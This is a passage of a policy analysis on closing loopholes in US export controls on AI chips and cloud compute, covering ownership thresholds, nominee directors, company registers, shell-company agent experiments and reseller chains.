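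A third gap concerns addresses. BIS lists some addresses because company-service firms there have been associated with high volumes of diversion, and an exporter needs a licence to deal with any company operating at one of them. But the Affiliates Rule does not extend that requirement to subsidiaries elsewhere unless BIS has also listed the parent by name, so a shell company at a listed address can own a customer at an unlisted one without triggering it. BIS reasons that such subsidiaries may not pose the same risk, and many honest companies do share a registered address.

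The rule has a more basic limitation for cloud compute, because it applies to exports and BIS has long held that renting out computing capacity is not an export. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026), a law firm's alert, includes cloud services among the contracts that would need ownership tracing. Tracing may be prudent where a service also transfers software or technology. But the rule would do little about plain chip rental, and would mainly help to stop a listed company's subsidiary from buying hardware for its own data centre.

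The rule was in force for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025, during trade negotiations with China. Under BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), it was to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 5 November, BIS filed a further suspension, to 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links to the truce between the two governments. The old standard therefore applies for now, and a wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company can again be outside the Entity List restrictions.

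The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) leaves the comments for later rulemaking. The repeated suspensions also cost companies money. In August 2026, Parker Poe advised clients to start preparing immediately for the November restart, and any that did paid to meet a date that BIS then moved.

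### A bill to make the rule permanent

Congress could make this decision instead of BIS. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Suppressing Tactics of Prohibited Shells Act* (2025), or STOP Shells Act, would require Commerce to apply the licence requirement to affiliates in which a listed company holds 50 percent or more "in aggregate, directly or indirectly". Representative Keith Self introduced the bill on 17 July 2025, before BIS issued its rule, and the House referred it to the Foreign Affairs Committee. A statement in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration's Closure of BIS Loophole* presents the bill as a way to write the BIS rule into law.

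The bill would mainly affect suspensions. Commerce could exempt a company only case by case, on national security grounds and after consulting three other departments, and would have to explain each waiver to Congress within two days. Suspending the whole requirement as part of a trade deal would be hard to reconcile with those limits.

The bill's ownership test is no stronger than the Affiliates Rule's, and in places it is less precise. It refers to affiliates owned by "an entity" on the list, so whether the 35 and 15 percent stakes in BIS's example would be added together is not entirely clear, although "in aggregate" suggests that they would. The bill does not explain how to count indirect stakes, and it has no test of control or financing and no instructions for an exporter that cannot find out the percentage.

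The Select Committee recommends passing the bill to stop blacklisted companies from buying through "nominally independent affiliates". It also lists six smuggling cases, several of which involved front companies, but it describes none of those front companies as a subsidiary of a blacklisted company. The bill would usefully make it harder for a large blacklisted group to buy through its own subsidiaries, but it would probably have made little difference to the smugglers.

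### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

The headquarters test has remained in force throughout, as BIS confirmed in its guidance of 31 May 2026 on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies. According to an account of the guidance on Mondaq, sellers must therefore establish where a recipient and its ultimate parent are headquartered before shipping chips to Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. BIS also pointed to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which suggests it expected some sellers to find mistakes in past shipments.

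This test would stop many structures that the Affiliates Rule misses, because it applies whether or not BIS has listed the parent. For example, it covers the unlisted sister company of a listed Chinese laboratory, since the two share a Chinese parent.

The difficulty returns when ownership is divided, because BIS does not state in its summary of the November 2026 rule how large a stake makes a shareholder a parent. If P is headquartered in Shanghai and controls 52 percent of the customer's votes through X and Y, a provider should probably treat P as the ultimate parent. If P then cuts its stake in X to 49 percent, its lawyers can argue that X is independent and that the customer has no parent. A Chinese group could also put a new holding company in Singapore at the top of the chain and describe the Singapore office as its headquarters. BIS could dispute this if the managers and engineers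 stayed in Shanghai, but the summary gives the provider no criteria for deciding.

The rule's diligence duty helps a little. The duty has no minimum percentage, so a provider should still look into P's 49 percent stake in X. But that stake does not itself create a licence requirement, and a provider that finds a 26.2 percent Chinese interest and nothing else still has to decide what to do about it.

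### Lower thresholds and tests of control

The simplest improvement would be a lower threshold. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation ordinarily sets the threshold for a beneficial owner at 25 percent, but allows the European Commission to set a lower one for higher-risk types of company. In the example, a 10 percent threshold on the multiplied share would catch P until it had reduced its holding in X to below 8.5 percent. By then P would have sold most of its holding and would find it much harder to direct X through its shares alone.

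P has to sell more shares to get below a lower threshold, but a friend can still buy them on P's behalf. Exporters would also have more owners to check, most of them harmless. BIS chose 50 percent partly for this reason, arguing that exporters already screen customers under the Treasury rule, so the same threshold would burden them less than a lower one.

A control test identifies who can make the company's decisions. Under FinCEN's 2022 rule on reporting company owners, for example, a person has substantial control if that person is a senior officer, can appoint or remove senior officers or most of the board, or has substantial influence over important decisions. Under this test, it would not matter whether P held 51 or 49 percent of X if P still chose X's directors and, through X, the customer's.

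Control can also come from money. A lender that can demand repayment at any time may have more influence than a shareholder with 30 percent, and a company with a single client will usually do what the client wants. A provider could therefore ask large customers to name their main lenders, anyone who guarantees their debts, and the sources of most of their revenue. It could check the answers against loan agreements, bank statements and audited accounts. A new company with no accounts would have to show where the money for the order came from.

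Cases in the Select Committee's report suggest that this information would be useful. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through a front company, ALX Solutions. Payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China rather than from the stated end users. In another case, prosecutors alleged that a Florida property company, Janford Realtor, bought restricted chips with $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. In both cases, the payments were a clearer sign of a link to China than the company's name or business.

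Revenue can be just as informative when nobody has broken the law. The committee cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had before the deal. An ownership chart for Aolani need not have included ByteDance, but asking who would pay for the expansion would have identified it at once. The same question has come up about the lenders to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips.

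A hidden party can also get around financing tests by lending through a bank or an investment fund in another country. Most data centre companies borrow heavily from ordinary lenders, who want interest and have no use for the chips. The provider would therefore have to focus on unusual terms, such as letting the borrower repay in computing time or letting the lender choose who uses the chips.

### Is control too vague to enforce?

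Companies object that control is a matter of opinion, whereas they can calculate an ownership percentage. British sanctions law shows that the worry is reasonable. It covers a company if it is reasonable to expect that a sanctioned person could, if he chose, have its affairs run as he wished. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal remarked that on this wording Vladimir Putin might control everything in Russia. The High Court took a narrower view the following month in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, looking for existing influence rather than influence that Putin could acquire. A compute rule based on control from China would raise the same question about every private Chinese company.

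The work is also expensive, and even the plain 50 percent test has proved difficult. Parker Poe warns that no commercial screening tool adds up stakes held by parties on different US blacklists, and that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may prohibit a company from obtaining the ownership data. BIS pointed out that vendors already carry out 50 percent analysis for Treasury sanctions. Both claims can be true, because the Affiliates Rule also requires exporters to combine the stakes of owners on several lists. BIS estimated that the rule would add only 245 licence applications a year. Parker Poe expects a surge, and BIS already has its longest licensing backlog in more than 30 years.

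These objections are stronger against a control test for every exporter than against one for large compute customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting enough H100s to reach the threshold in the November 2026 rule costs around $13 million a year, and a few days of a lawyer's time would add little to that. There are also far fewer such customers than buyers of ordinary American goods, which the Affiliates Rule would cover too.

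A regulator can also make control much less vague by listing facts that create a presumption of it, such as the right to appoint directors, a guarantee for most of the company's debt, a loan on unusual terms, or a claim on most of the computing output. The customer could then rebut the presumption. The Treasury's agreement on En+ relied on facts of this kind, such as voting caps and independent directors, rather than on a general view of Deripaska's influence.

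Some cases would remain doubtful, and these could be handled as they are under red flag 29. An exporter that cannot work out the percentage applies to BIS, which returns the application if no licence is needed and may publish the answer for others. A provider unsure about control could do the same before switching on the chips. The customer would have to wait for the answer, which gives it a reason to be open about its owners and lenders. But BIS would need enough staff to answer in weeks, or honest customers would rent elsewhere. Both the presumption and the referral also depend on the provider receiving true answers about directors, debts and output, which a customer with something to hide has reason to falsify.

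## Nominees, front companies and unchecked declarations

A provider that asks a customer who owns it must also decide whether to believe the answer. Since 2016, most UK companies have had to name their "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, and for nine years Britain published these declarations with very little checking. The term covers anyone who holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence or control in some other way. This definition is about as broad as the one in Commerce's 2024 proposal, so its wording had little to do with the register's problems.

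### What companies filed

In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness and volunteers from DataKind UK analysed more than 10 million records from Companies House, the government registrar. They combined the register as it stood on 1 March 2018 with other data, such as lists of politicians, and wrote programs to search for mistakes and suspicious filings. They also put the records into a graph database, which stores the links between companies and makes it easier to follow control through several layers.

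About 3.6 million companies, or 87 percent, named at least one person, and the average company had 1.13 controllers. The researchers looked more closely at four kinds of filing that could hide an owner.

| Declared controller | Companies | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 335,010 | No shareholder has more than 25 percent |
| A foreign company that probably does not qualify | 10,150 | The company misunderstood the rules |
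| A person who controls more than 100 companies | More than 9,000 | An agent is holding ready-made companies for sale |
| A company in a circle that leads back to the first | 328 | Someone made a clerical error |

Some of the patterns in these counts are hard to explain innocently, although the counts don't show how many companies lied. At addresses shared by more than 100 companies, an average of 3 percent declared that nobody controlled them, but at a few addresses 99 percent did. At one business centre in Leeds, 95 percent of the 1,157 companies made this declaration, and a man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion was the director of 761 of them. Of the foreign companies that probably did not qualify as controllers, 72 percent had links to a secrecy jurisdiction.

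One such filing can hide the owner of many companies. Global Witness found another 46,042 companies in structures that ended in a company claiming to have no controller. If Cedar Group filed that claim, Alder and Birch could each truthfully name the company above it, and a provider that read all three filings would still not find the person who owns them.

The register accepted mistakes as well as lies. In 2017 a property company belonging to Jeremy Hunt, then a cabinet minister, declared that it had no controller, although he and his wife each held more than 25 percent of it. His spokesman blamed an accountant's error. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors registered as Jesus Christ and Darth Vader.

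Even unchecked declarations may deter some people. Scottish limited partnerships, which had featured in several money-laundering scandals, had to start naming their controllers in June 2017. By the last quarter of that year, new registrations were 80 percent below their peak at the end of 2015. Global Witness credits the disclosure rule, but the scandals had also drawn attention to these partnerships, and the people who stopped using them may have switched to another kind of company.

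Publication also allowed volunteers to find the odd filings. Cloud providers' customer records are private, so only a government that collected them could check them in the same way.

### How a nominee works in law

Under English law, a company treats a nominee shareholder as the owner of her shares because her name is on its list of members. A private agreement requires her to vote as instructed and pass on the dividends. The rules on significant control, however, treat the shares as belonging to the person she holds them for. Cedar's retired accountant could therefore lawfully hold the businessman's shares in a British company, but she could not truthfully name herself as its controller.

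Under English law, a nominee director owes the company the same duties as any other director, including a duty to exercise independent judgement, so one who signs documents without question is probably breaking the law. The person giving the orders may count as a "shadow director" and owe duties too. In practice, the nominator can still keep control. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) describes powers of attorney that let the real owner run the company, and undated resignation letters that the nominee signs in advance.

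Many nominees are harmless. Brokers hold shares in their own names for clients, and large investors appoint directors to look after their interests. FATF therefore does not require countries to ban nominee arrangements. Recommendation 24, its standard on company ownership, calls on countries to do at least one of three things, which are to make nominees disclose their status and their nominator to the company and the register, to license nominees and have the authorities record whom they act for, or to ban nominee arrangements and enforce the ban.

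FATF tightened its requirements on nominees when it revised Recommendation 24 in March 2022. Its *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) also asks countries to draw on several sources of ownership information, including the company itself and a public register or an equally efficient alternative, and to ensure the information is accurate "based on verification".

Disclosure and licensing work best for professional nominees who advertise their services. They do little about a relative who informally agrees to lend his name. FATF accepts that preventive measures are hard to apply where there is no written contract, and for these informal nominees it recommends relying more on penalties for false declarations.

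The guidance requires verifying both that the named person exists and is who they claim to be, and that this person exercises the rights of an owner without acting on someone else's instructions. A passport is good evidence of identity but no evidence that the person is acting independently as an owner.

### Britain starts checking identities

Companies House began compulsory identity checks on 18 November 2025. New directors must pass one before taking up the post, new controllers have 14 days, and existing directors and controllers had staggered deadlines over the following year. They can use a government website or an authorised agent, although experiments on company-formation agents give some reason to worry about how carefully agents check.

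A year later, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90 percent of live companies had complied. The registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments, and the process had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) gives the exact figure on 11 November as 88.1 percent, with another 11.4 percent of companies on a route to compliance or enforcement.

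Geary (2026) reports in *Millions of directors still unverified* that 55 percent of directors had confirmed a verified identity by the end of June, but only 42 percent of people with significant control had. Different deadlines may explain some of the gap. Spotlight on Corruption noted that, as of June, the government had set no date for extending the checks to limited partnerships, companies that serve as directors, or the officers of companies that control other companies.

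The checks should make it much harder to register an invented person or a stolen name, and they may already have exposed some. A company cannot file its annual statement until every director has verified their identity. *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, an analysis by the software company Shareflo, found 33,675 companies that had become seriously late with the statement, were still late in September 2026 and had at least one director with no sign of verification. Shareflo suspects that many of these directors cannot prove who they are. Others may be slow, ill or no longer interested in the company, and the data do not show which explanation applies to whom.

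Fraudsters who can't invent a director can hire a real person instead. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes a scheme that recruited ordinary people on Facebook, offering £450 each time, up to four times. One British woman had 23 definite or possible director appointments, most of them short. A resident of the Philippines typically replaced her after a few months, and the company was later dissolved. The companies existed to claim tax incentives, which she almost certainly didn't know.

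The tax authority had responded to earlier frauds by limiting the incentives to companies with UK directors, so the scheme's organisers paid British recruits to serve as directors. Tax Policy Associates predicted that identity checks would also greatly increase the number of hired directors, since they are real people with genuine documents. Nobody seems to have published a count that would test this, and a hired director would appear in the official results as a successful verification.

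So far the penalties have been for failures to verify. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first three convictions in September, with fines of £80, £166 and £307 plus costs. Two directors had verified after their deadlines, and the third had let one of them keep acting as a director. Even the largest fine is less than the Facebook fee for a single company. Knowingly making a false statement about who controls a company is a more serious offence that can lead to prison, but it is much harder to prove.

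### What a provider can look up in the United States

The United States has instead narrowed its disclosure rules. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from January 2024 most companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which expected more than 30 million reports. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, because the Treasury wanted to spare small businesses the burden. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they could leave out any owners who were US persons.

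Investigators lost more than cloud providers, which had never had access to the database. The law opened it to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to financial institutions carrying out their own checks. If a provider had reported a suspicious order from an American company, an official could have compared the owner the company named to the provider with the owner it named to FinCEN.

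Under a FinCEN rule from 2016, banks must still identify the beneficial owners of a company that opens an account, but they may rely on the company's own statement of who those people are unless they know of facts that cast doubt on it. They then verify the identity of the people named. As with the British passport check, someone hired to pose as the owner can pass with a genuine passport.

On 17 November 2026, one day after BIS filed its cloud rule, FinCEN proposed three changes to banks' customer checks. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that the proposal would make permanent an existing exemption, under which banks do not have to collect ownership details again each time an existing customer opens another account. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other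 risk factors justify it, and would stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

The law firm welcomes the first change because asking the same customer the same questions has little value. This is mostly right, since a nominee will give the same answer twice. But somebody can buy an existing company along with its bank account, and a new form would at least force the buyer to lie or disclose the change of ownership. The other two changes concern the named person's identity and don't help reveal whether that person is acting for someone else.

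A provider checking an American customer can therefore use only state company registers, securities filings if the company is publicly listed, court and property records, and commercial databases built largely from these. Delaware, where many American companies are formed, does not ask for the owners' names at formation. The register check that Egan and Heim proposed would confirm that a private American company exists but reveal almost nothing about who owns it. For a British customer, the provider can search the company register for free and find a named controller, who has probably had an identity check by now.

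A provider could ask the customer for a copy of the ownership information it gave its bank. The copy proves little by itself because it comes from the customer, but lying to a bank is a federal crime, and some people would hesitate to give the provider a different version.

### Sophgo: a real company with somebody else's chip

Front companies are a harder problem than hired directors because their ownership papers can be entirely accurate. Sophgo was a real Chinese chip designer when it ordered the components from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's processors. The diversion became known in October 2024, when researchers found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

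No published evidence shows that TSMC knew where the chips were going. But TSMC needed the full design to make the chip, so it could see that the chip was for AI, and it knew that Sophgo had ordered nearly three million. Heim told Reuters in 2025 that TSMC should not have made such a design for a company headquartered in China, given the risk that it would reach a restricted firm like Huawei. That risk is easier to see in hindsight, and many Chinese companies design AI chips for themselves. Still, TSMC could have asked which products would use millions of these components and who was buying them.

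According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and cut ties with other customers over similar concerns. In January 2025 BIS changed the rules for chip manufacturers. It now presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the chip meets technical limits, such as having fewer than 30 billion transistors. The committee objects that a designer can stay just below the limit and still get a powerful chip. The presumption still improves on taking the customer's word, because the manufacturer can measure the chip itself.

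A cloud provider could use a similar presumption. Until Alder showed otherwise, the provider would assume that its order for several thousand chips on a fast network was for a large training run on behalf of an unknown party.

### Cadence: a name that the sales staff understood

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. According to the Justice Department, its Chinese subsidiary had supplied a customer called Central South CAD Center, which was another name for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations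 of nuclear explosions.

Employees in China knew who the customer was. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to use the CAD Center name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. The Justice Department found that staff hid the customer's connection to the university from the company's export compliance team. Someone in California who searched the blacklist for the name on the order could have missed that connection, but would have had a much better chance of finding it by reading the Chinese correspondence or asking where engineers went to service the equipment.

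The case shows that the seller, as well as the customer, may be dishonest in a KYC check. A large cloud customer's account manager and support engineers know it best, but the account manager may earn a commission on the rental. The provider therefore needs an approver who is not paid on the sale, has access to the support records, and can read the language the sales staff write in.

### Ways to test an answer

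The best place to start is with independent records, meaning those made for another purpose by people with no reason to help with this order. Alder's tax filings, payroll and audited accounts would show whether it has engineers and income, and the provider could ask Alder to have its bank or auditor send them directly. Company registers are weaker evidence, but they can show patterns. Checking how many other companies the named owner controls takes little effort and would rarely trouble an honest customer, since Global Witness found only 31 people who controlled more than 100 companies each.

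Warning signs should prompt questions rather than automatic refusals. Tax Policy Associates found in May 2025 that the 900,000 UK companies with no UK director were 17 times more likely to show signs of fraud than companies with at least one. Yet many of the 900,000 must be ordinary subsidiaries of foreign businesses. Combining several signs narrows the list. When Global Witness scored companies on a set of warning signs, only 2,682 had three or more, few enough for investigators to work through. The signs do not themselves show wrongdoing.

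An interview costs little compared with an order of this size. The women recruited on Facebook would have struggled to explain why their companies needed thousands of chips for three months. The retired accountant might manage it with some preparation, so the provider should also speak to whoever will run the computation and ask about the model, the data and the team. Engineers from the barred institute could answer these questions well while pretending to work for Alder, but their names would then have to appear on Alder's payroll. Interviews are therefore more useful when the provider also checks records. No published trial seems to have measured how often interviews expose a nominee.

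Tests of business substance check whether a company has staff, premises and customers. They would stop a shell company set up last month, but Sophgo would have passed, and an honest AI start-up with six employees and a large investment might fail. A better test is whether the order fits the business. The start-up can show who invested and what it plans to build. A web-hosting company that suddenly wants 5,000 H100s should have new customers to match, and the provider can ask who they are.

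Personal liability deters people who have something to lose and understand the risk. Tax Policy Associates suggests making new directors type out a warning that they could face prosecution for acting on another person's behalf without declaring it. It also wants widely publicised prosecutions, which it admits may sound harsh. A senior officer of a cloud customer could similarly sign a statement naming the customer's controllers and intended users. This might well deter an accountant, but it would do much less to deter a nominee in a country that will not extradite her, so a provider should want at least one signatory whom the courts can reach.

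Since 2020, British banks and other regulated firms have had to tell Companies House when the register differs from what they know about a customer's owners. Cloud providers have no such duty. FATF treats these reports as a supplement to verification and advises countries to limit them to differences that matter, because the volume can be very high. Volume should be less of a problem for large compute customers, because there are few of them. The United States has no public ownership register to correct, so providers there would have to report to BIS or FinCEN, which could compare Alder's answers to different providers. If a customer tells everyone the same lie, its paperwork will be consistent but may still conflict with what the provider's own staff have seen, so the duty should cover those conflicts too.

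## Resellers, agents and other intermediaries

A provider can interview a customer, check its records and report discrepancies only if it deals with that customer directly. When the customer buys through a reseller, the provider depends on the reseller to ask the questions and pass on honest answers.

Suppose a reseller called Alder rents 1,000 H100s from a large cloud operator for a year at $2 per chip-hour and rents them out at $2.20. The operator checks Alder's papers, finds them in order and requires Alder by contract to check its own customers. One customer, a software company, takes 800 of the chips and lets engineers at the barred institute use them. The operator has checked Alder, and Alder may have checked the software company, but each relied on its own customer to vet anyone further down the chain, and nobody has checked the engineers.

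Alder is better placed than the operator to question the software company, but it has more to lose. With every chip rented out, Alder earns a margin of about $1.75 million a year. If the software company leaves over an awkward question, Alder loses almost $1.3 million in revenue a month and still owes the operator the full rent. The operator loses nothing as long as Alder pays, but six weeks without a replacement customer would wipe out Alder's margin for the year.

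The engineers can also choose which resellers to approach, so one careful reseller makes little difference if they can go to another. If 20 resellers each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing to ask who would use the chips, the chance that at least one would fail to ask would be 88 percent.

### Thousands of emails to company-formation agents

Researchers have tested this kind of intermediary in the market for shell companies. Company-formation agents file a new company's papers, pay the government fee and often supply nominee directors. Findley, Nielson and Sharman argue in *Global Shell Games* (2012) that only agents can realistically establish who owns a shell company. Police powers mostly stop at the border, and the researchers knew of only one company register, Jersey's, that held owners' identities at the time. If an agent doesn't ask who the owner is, investigators have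 no record to find later. In an earlier exercise, one agent replied that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

The team invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep business confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers varied the details of the emails at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to those details.

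In the placebo version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little perceived corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant worked in government procurement and came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions included a mention of FATF's identification rule, a warning about penalties or an offer to pay extra for confidentiality.

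An agent complied fully if it asked for a certified or notarised copy of a government photo identity document, and partly if it asked for weaker identification. Across all versions, 48 percent of replies did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. The table covers the international sample, which included only 63 American agents. The last column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out agents that did not reply.

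| Email | Sent | No ID required | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply | Certified ID, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% | 34% |
| Corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% | 33% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% | 37% |
| FATF rule mentioned | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% | 33% |
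| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% | 32% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% | 28% |

International standards call for closer scrutiny of riskier customers, so agents should have asked an official-sounding consultant from Uzbekistan who wanted secrecy much tougher questions than a Dane. Findley and colleagues stress that agents were instead less likely to demand certified documents in response to the corruption email than from the placebo consultants. Most of that difference comes from agents not replying. Among those that replied, almost the same share demanded certified documents in both groups. Comparing only the replies is less reliable, because agents that answer a suspicious email may differ from those that ignore it. Neither comparison shows that the corruption email led to closer scrutiny.

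The terrorism email had more effect. Fewer agents answered it, and the share of enquiries in which an agent offered a company without identification fell from 8.7 to 5.4 percent.

Most of the agents that never replied were probably not screening out risky customers, so their silence doesn't make the results much less alarming. When the researchers wrote to them again, asking only whether they were still in business, 91 percent of those in the international sample ignored that email too.

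The effect of offering extra money is harder to interpret. It reduced demands for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, and the researchers conclude that many agents will break the rules for a bribe. But agents also became less likely to offer their services without asking for any identification, though this change was not statistically significant. Perhaps the money led some agents to relax their checks and made others suspicious.

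### Why the tax havens did better

The researchers calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of enquiries a customer would have to make before an agent offered a company without asking for identification. It was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in developed countries. Among countries that received at least 25 enquiries, agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and the Seychelles never made such an offer.

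In a separate sample of 1,722 American agents, 41.5 percent of those that replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 percent internationally, and only ten replies included a request for notarised documents. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* gives a small example from 2012, when an NPR journalist ordered companies in Belize and Delaware and only the Belize agent asked for identification.

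Supervision is a likely reason for the gap. In several places that license agents and inspect their records, agents in the experiment almost always required identification, whereas the United States did not license agents. Mentioning FATF's rule made little difference anywhere, but in the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service reduced offers that required no identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of enquiries. Agents seem to have paid more attention to an authority that could realistically audit them.

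Where there are no inspections or penalties, an agent may also break no law by failing to ask who its clients are. In December 2009, officials in Bangkok found North Korean arms bound for Iran on a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company. A court convicted Lu Zhang, the company's listed director, on 74 counts of giving a false address, but discharged her once it was clear that she knew of no other crimes. Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in their 2014 book, also called *Global Shell Games*, that GT Group, the agent behind the company, otherwise broke no New Zealand law.

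The researchers recorded what agents told a stranger by email but never completed a purchase, so some agents might have asked for a passport before taking payment. A nominee with a genuine passport could have satisfied even the strictest agents. A shell company often sells for a few hundred dollars, which leaves little money for checks, whereas a reseller renting out 1,000 advanced chips earns enough to spend a few days on them.

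### What changed when the researchers tried again

The researchers repeated the agent experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. Offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of enquiries, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. But refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, so some agents became more cautious.

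The differences are small, and the second round used a larger, more thoroughly compiled list of agents, so the results do not establish that agents became worse. They also give no sign that a decade of legislation made them better. The same paper compares a 2010 score of each jurisdiction's written rules with how well its agents behaved in the first experiment. The scores explain about 17 percent of the variation, which the paper calls a relatively strong relationship, but most of the variation has other causes. The United States did much worse than its written rules would suggest.

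In their later experiment, the researchers tested banks, which generally face much closer supervision than agents. They set up real companies instead of inventing customers, a dozen according to the replication data for *Banking Bad?*. They wrote in these companies' names to all the world's internationally connected banks, asking to open corporate accounts. Some companies looked like risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The amount of money on offer also varied.

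Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that risk made hardly any difference to whether banks replied to an email, offered their services or properly identified the owners. More surprisingly, the size of the deposit made hardly any difference either. If banks neglected their checks because they feared losing business, a larger deposit should have made them more careless. The researchers suggest that banks were following habits and standard procedures regardless of the email's content.

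This is a problem for the argument that intermediaries don't ask questions because they fear losing customers. The argument still seems right for Alder, which depends on one tenant for most of its income, but no single new account matters much to a large bank. Fear of losing customers is therefore probably only part of the explanation, and a rule that relies on a reseller's judgement of risk may fail even when the reseller has no reason to ignore warning signs. A fixed set of questions for every order above a certain size would be safer, because the reseller would not first have to notice that something was wrong.

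Fixed questions can also become a formality. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, complained in 2019 that preventive measures in banks had become a "tick-box process" (quoted by Findley, Gullo and colleagues). Still, a routine is more useful if it includes asking who will use the chips.

### The wholesaler in the Panama Papers

The emails reached agents directly, but many owners of shell companies never deal with the agent that formed their company. Some agents are wholesalers, which look after tens of thousands of companies and sell them through other businesses. The best-known example is Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose 11.5 million leaked files became the Panama Papers in April 2016.

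The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which coordinated the reporting, found more than 200,000 companies, trusts and foundations in the files. Mossack Fonseca had worked with more than 14,000 banks, law firms and other middlemen to set them up. The firm regarded these middlemen as its clients and said in its defence that they had their own duty to check the people they acted for. They often did, but relying on them left Mossack Fonseca with little idea of who owned the companies. ICIJ reported that a 2015 internal audit found the firm knew the real owners of only 204 of its 14,086 companies in the Seychelles.

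Agents in the Seychelles had a perfect record in the email experiment. The two findings are compatible. An agent can be strict with a stranger who writes to it, because the stranger is obviously a new customer, and still know nothing about the person behind the fiftieth company ordered by an established law firm that is a familiar client.

ICIJ reported in 2018, based on a second leak, that Mossack Fonseca still could not identify the owners of more than 70 percent of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands two months after learning of the first breach. A middleman's promise to supply information on request is worth little if the middleman never collected it, has closed or relied on somebody else for it.

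### Who stands between the chip and its user

The chain of businesses that supplies compute can be as long as the one that sold Mossack Fonseca's companies. One company may own the chips and lease them to another that runs them. A landlord may supply only the building, power and cooling. The cloud operator runs the machines and sells access to them, sometimes through resellers. A GPU marketplace matches people who have spare graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work, with people who want to rent them. One company can fill several of these roles.

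The duties in the table are based on Simpson Thacher's summary of the proposal, *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024), and on BIS's explanation of § 744.24. Where neither source settles a point, the entry is a plain reading of the text.

| Party | Whom or what it can normally see | 2024 proposal | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | The company leasing the chips | None, unless it also sold computing services | Licence if it makes a covered export or transfer |
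| Data-centre landlord | Its tenant and the power the tenant uses | Probably none | The owner of the data centre may need a licence, but a landlord's position is unclear |
| Cloud operator | Accounts, payments and usage | US operators identify foreign customers and oversee foreign resellers | Licence above the threshold, and "robust due diligence" on customers |
| Reseller | Its own customers | Foreign resellers of US services run their own programmes | No clear duty if it has no chips, though its customers count as the operator's indirect users |
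| GPU marketplace | Account details and payments | Depends on whether it sells computing or only makes introductions | Same uncertainty as for a reseller |
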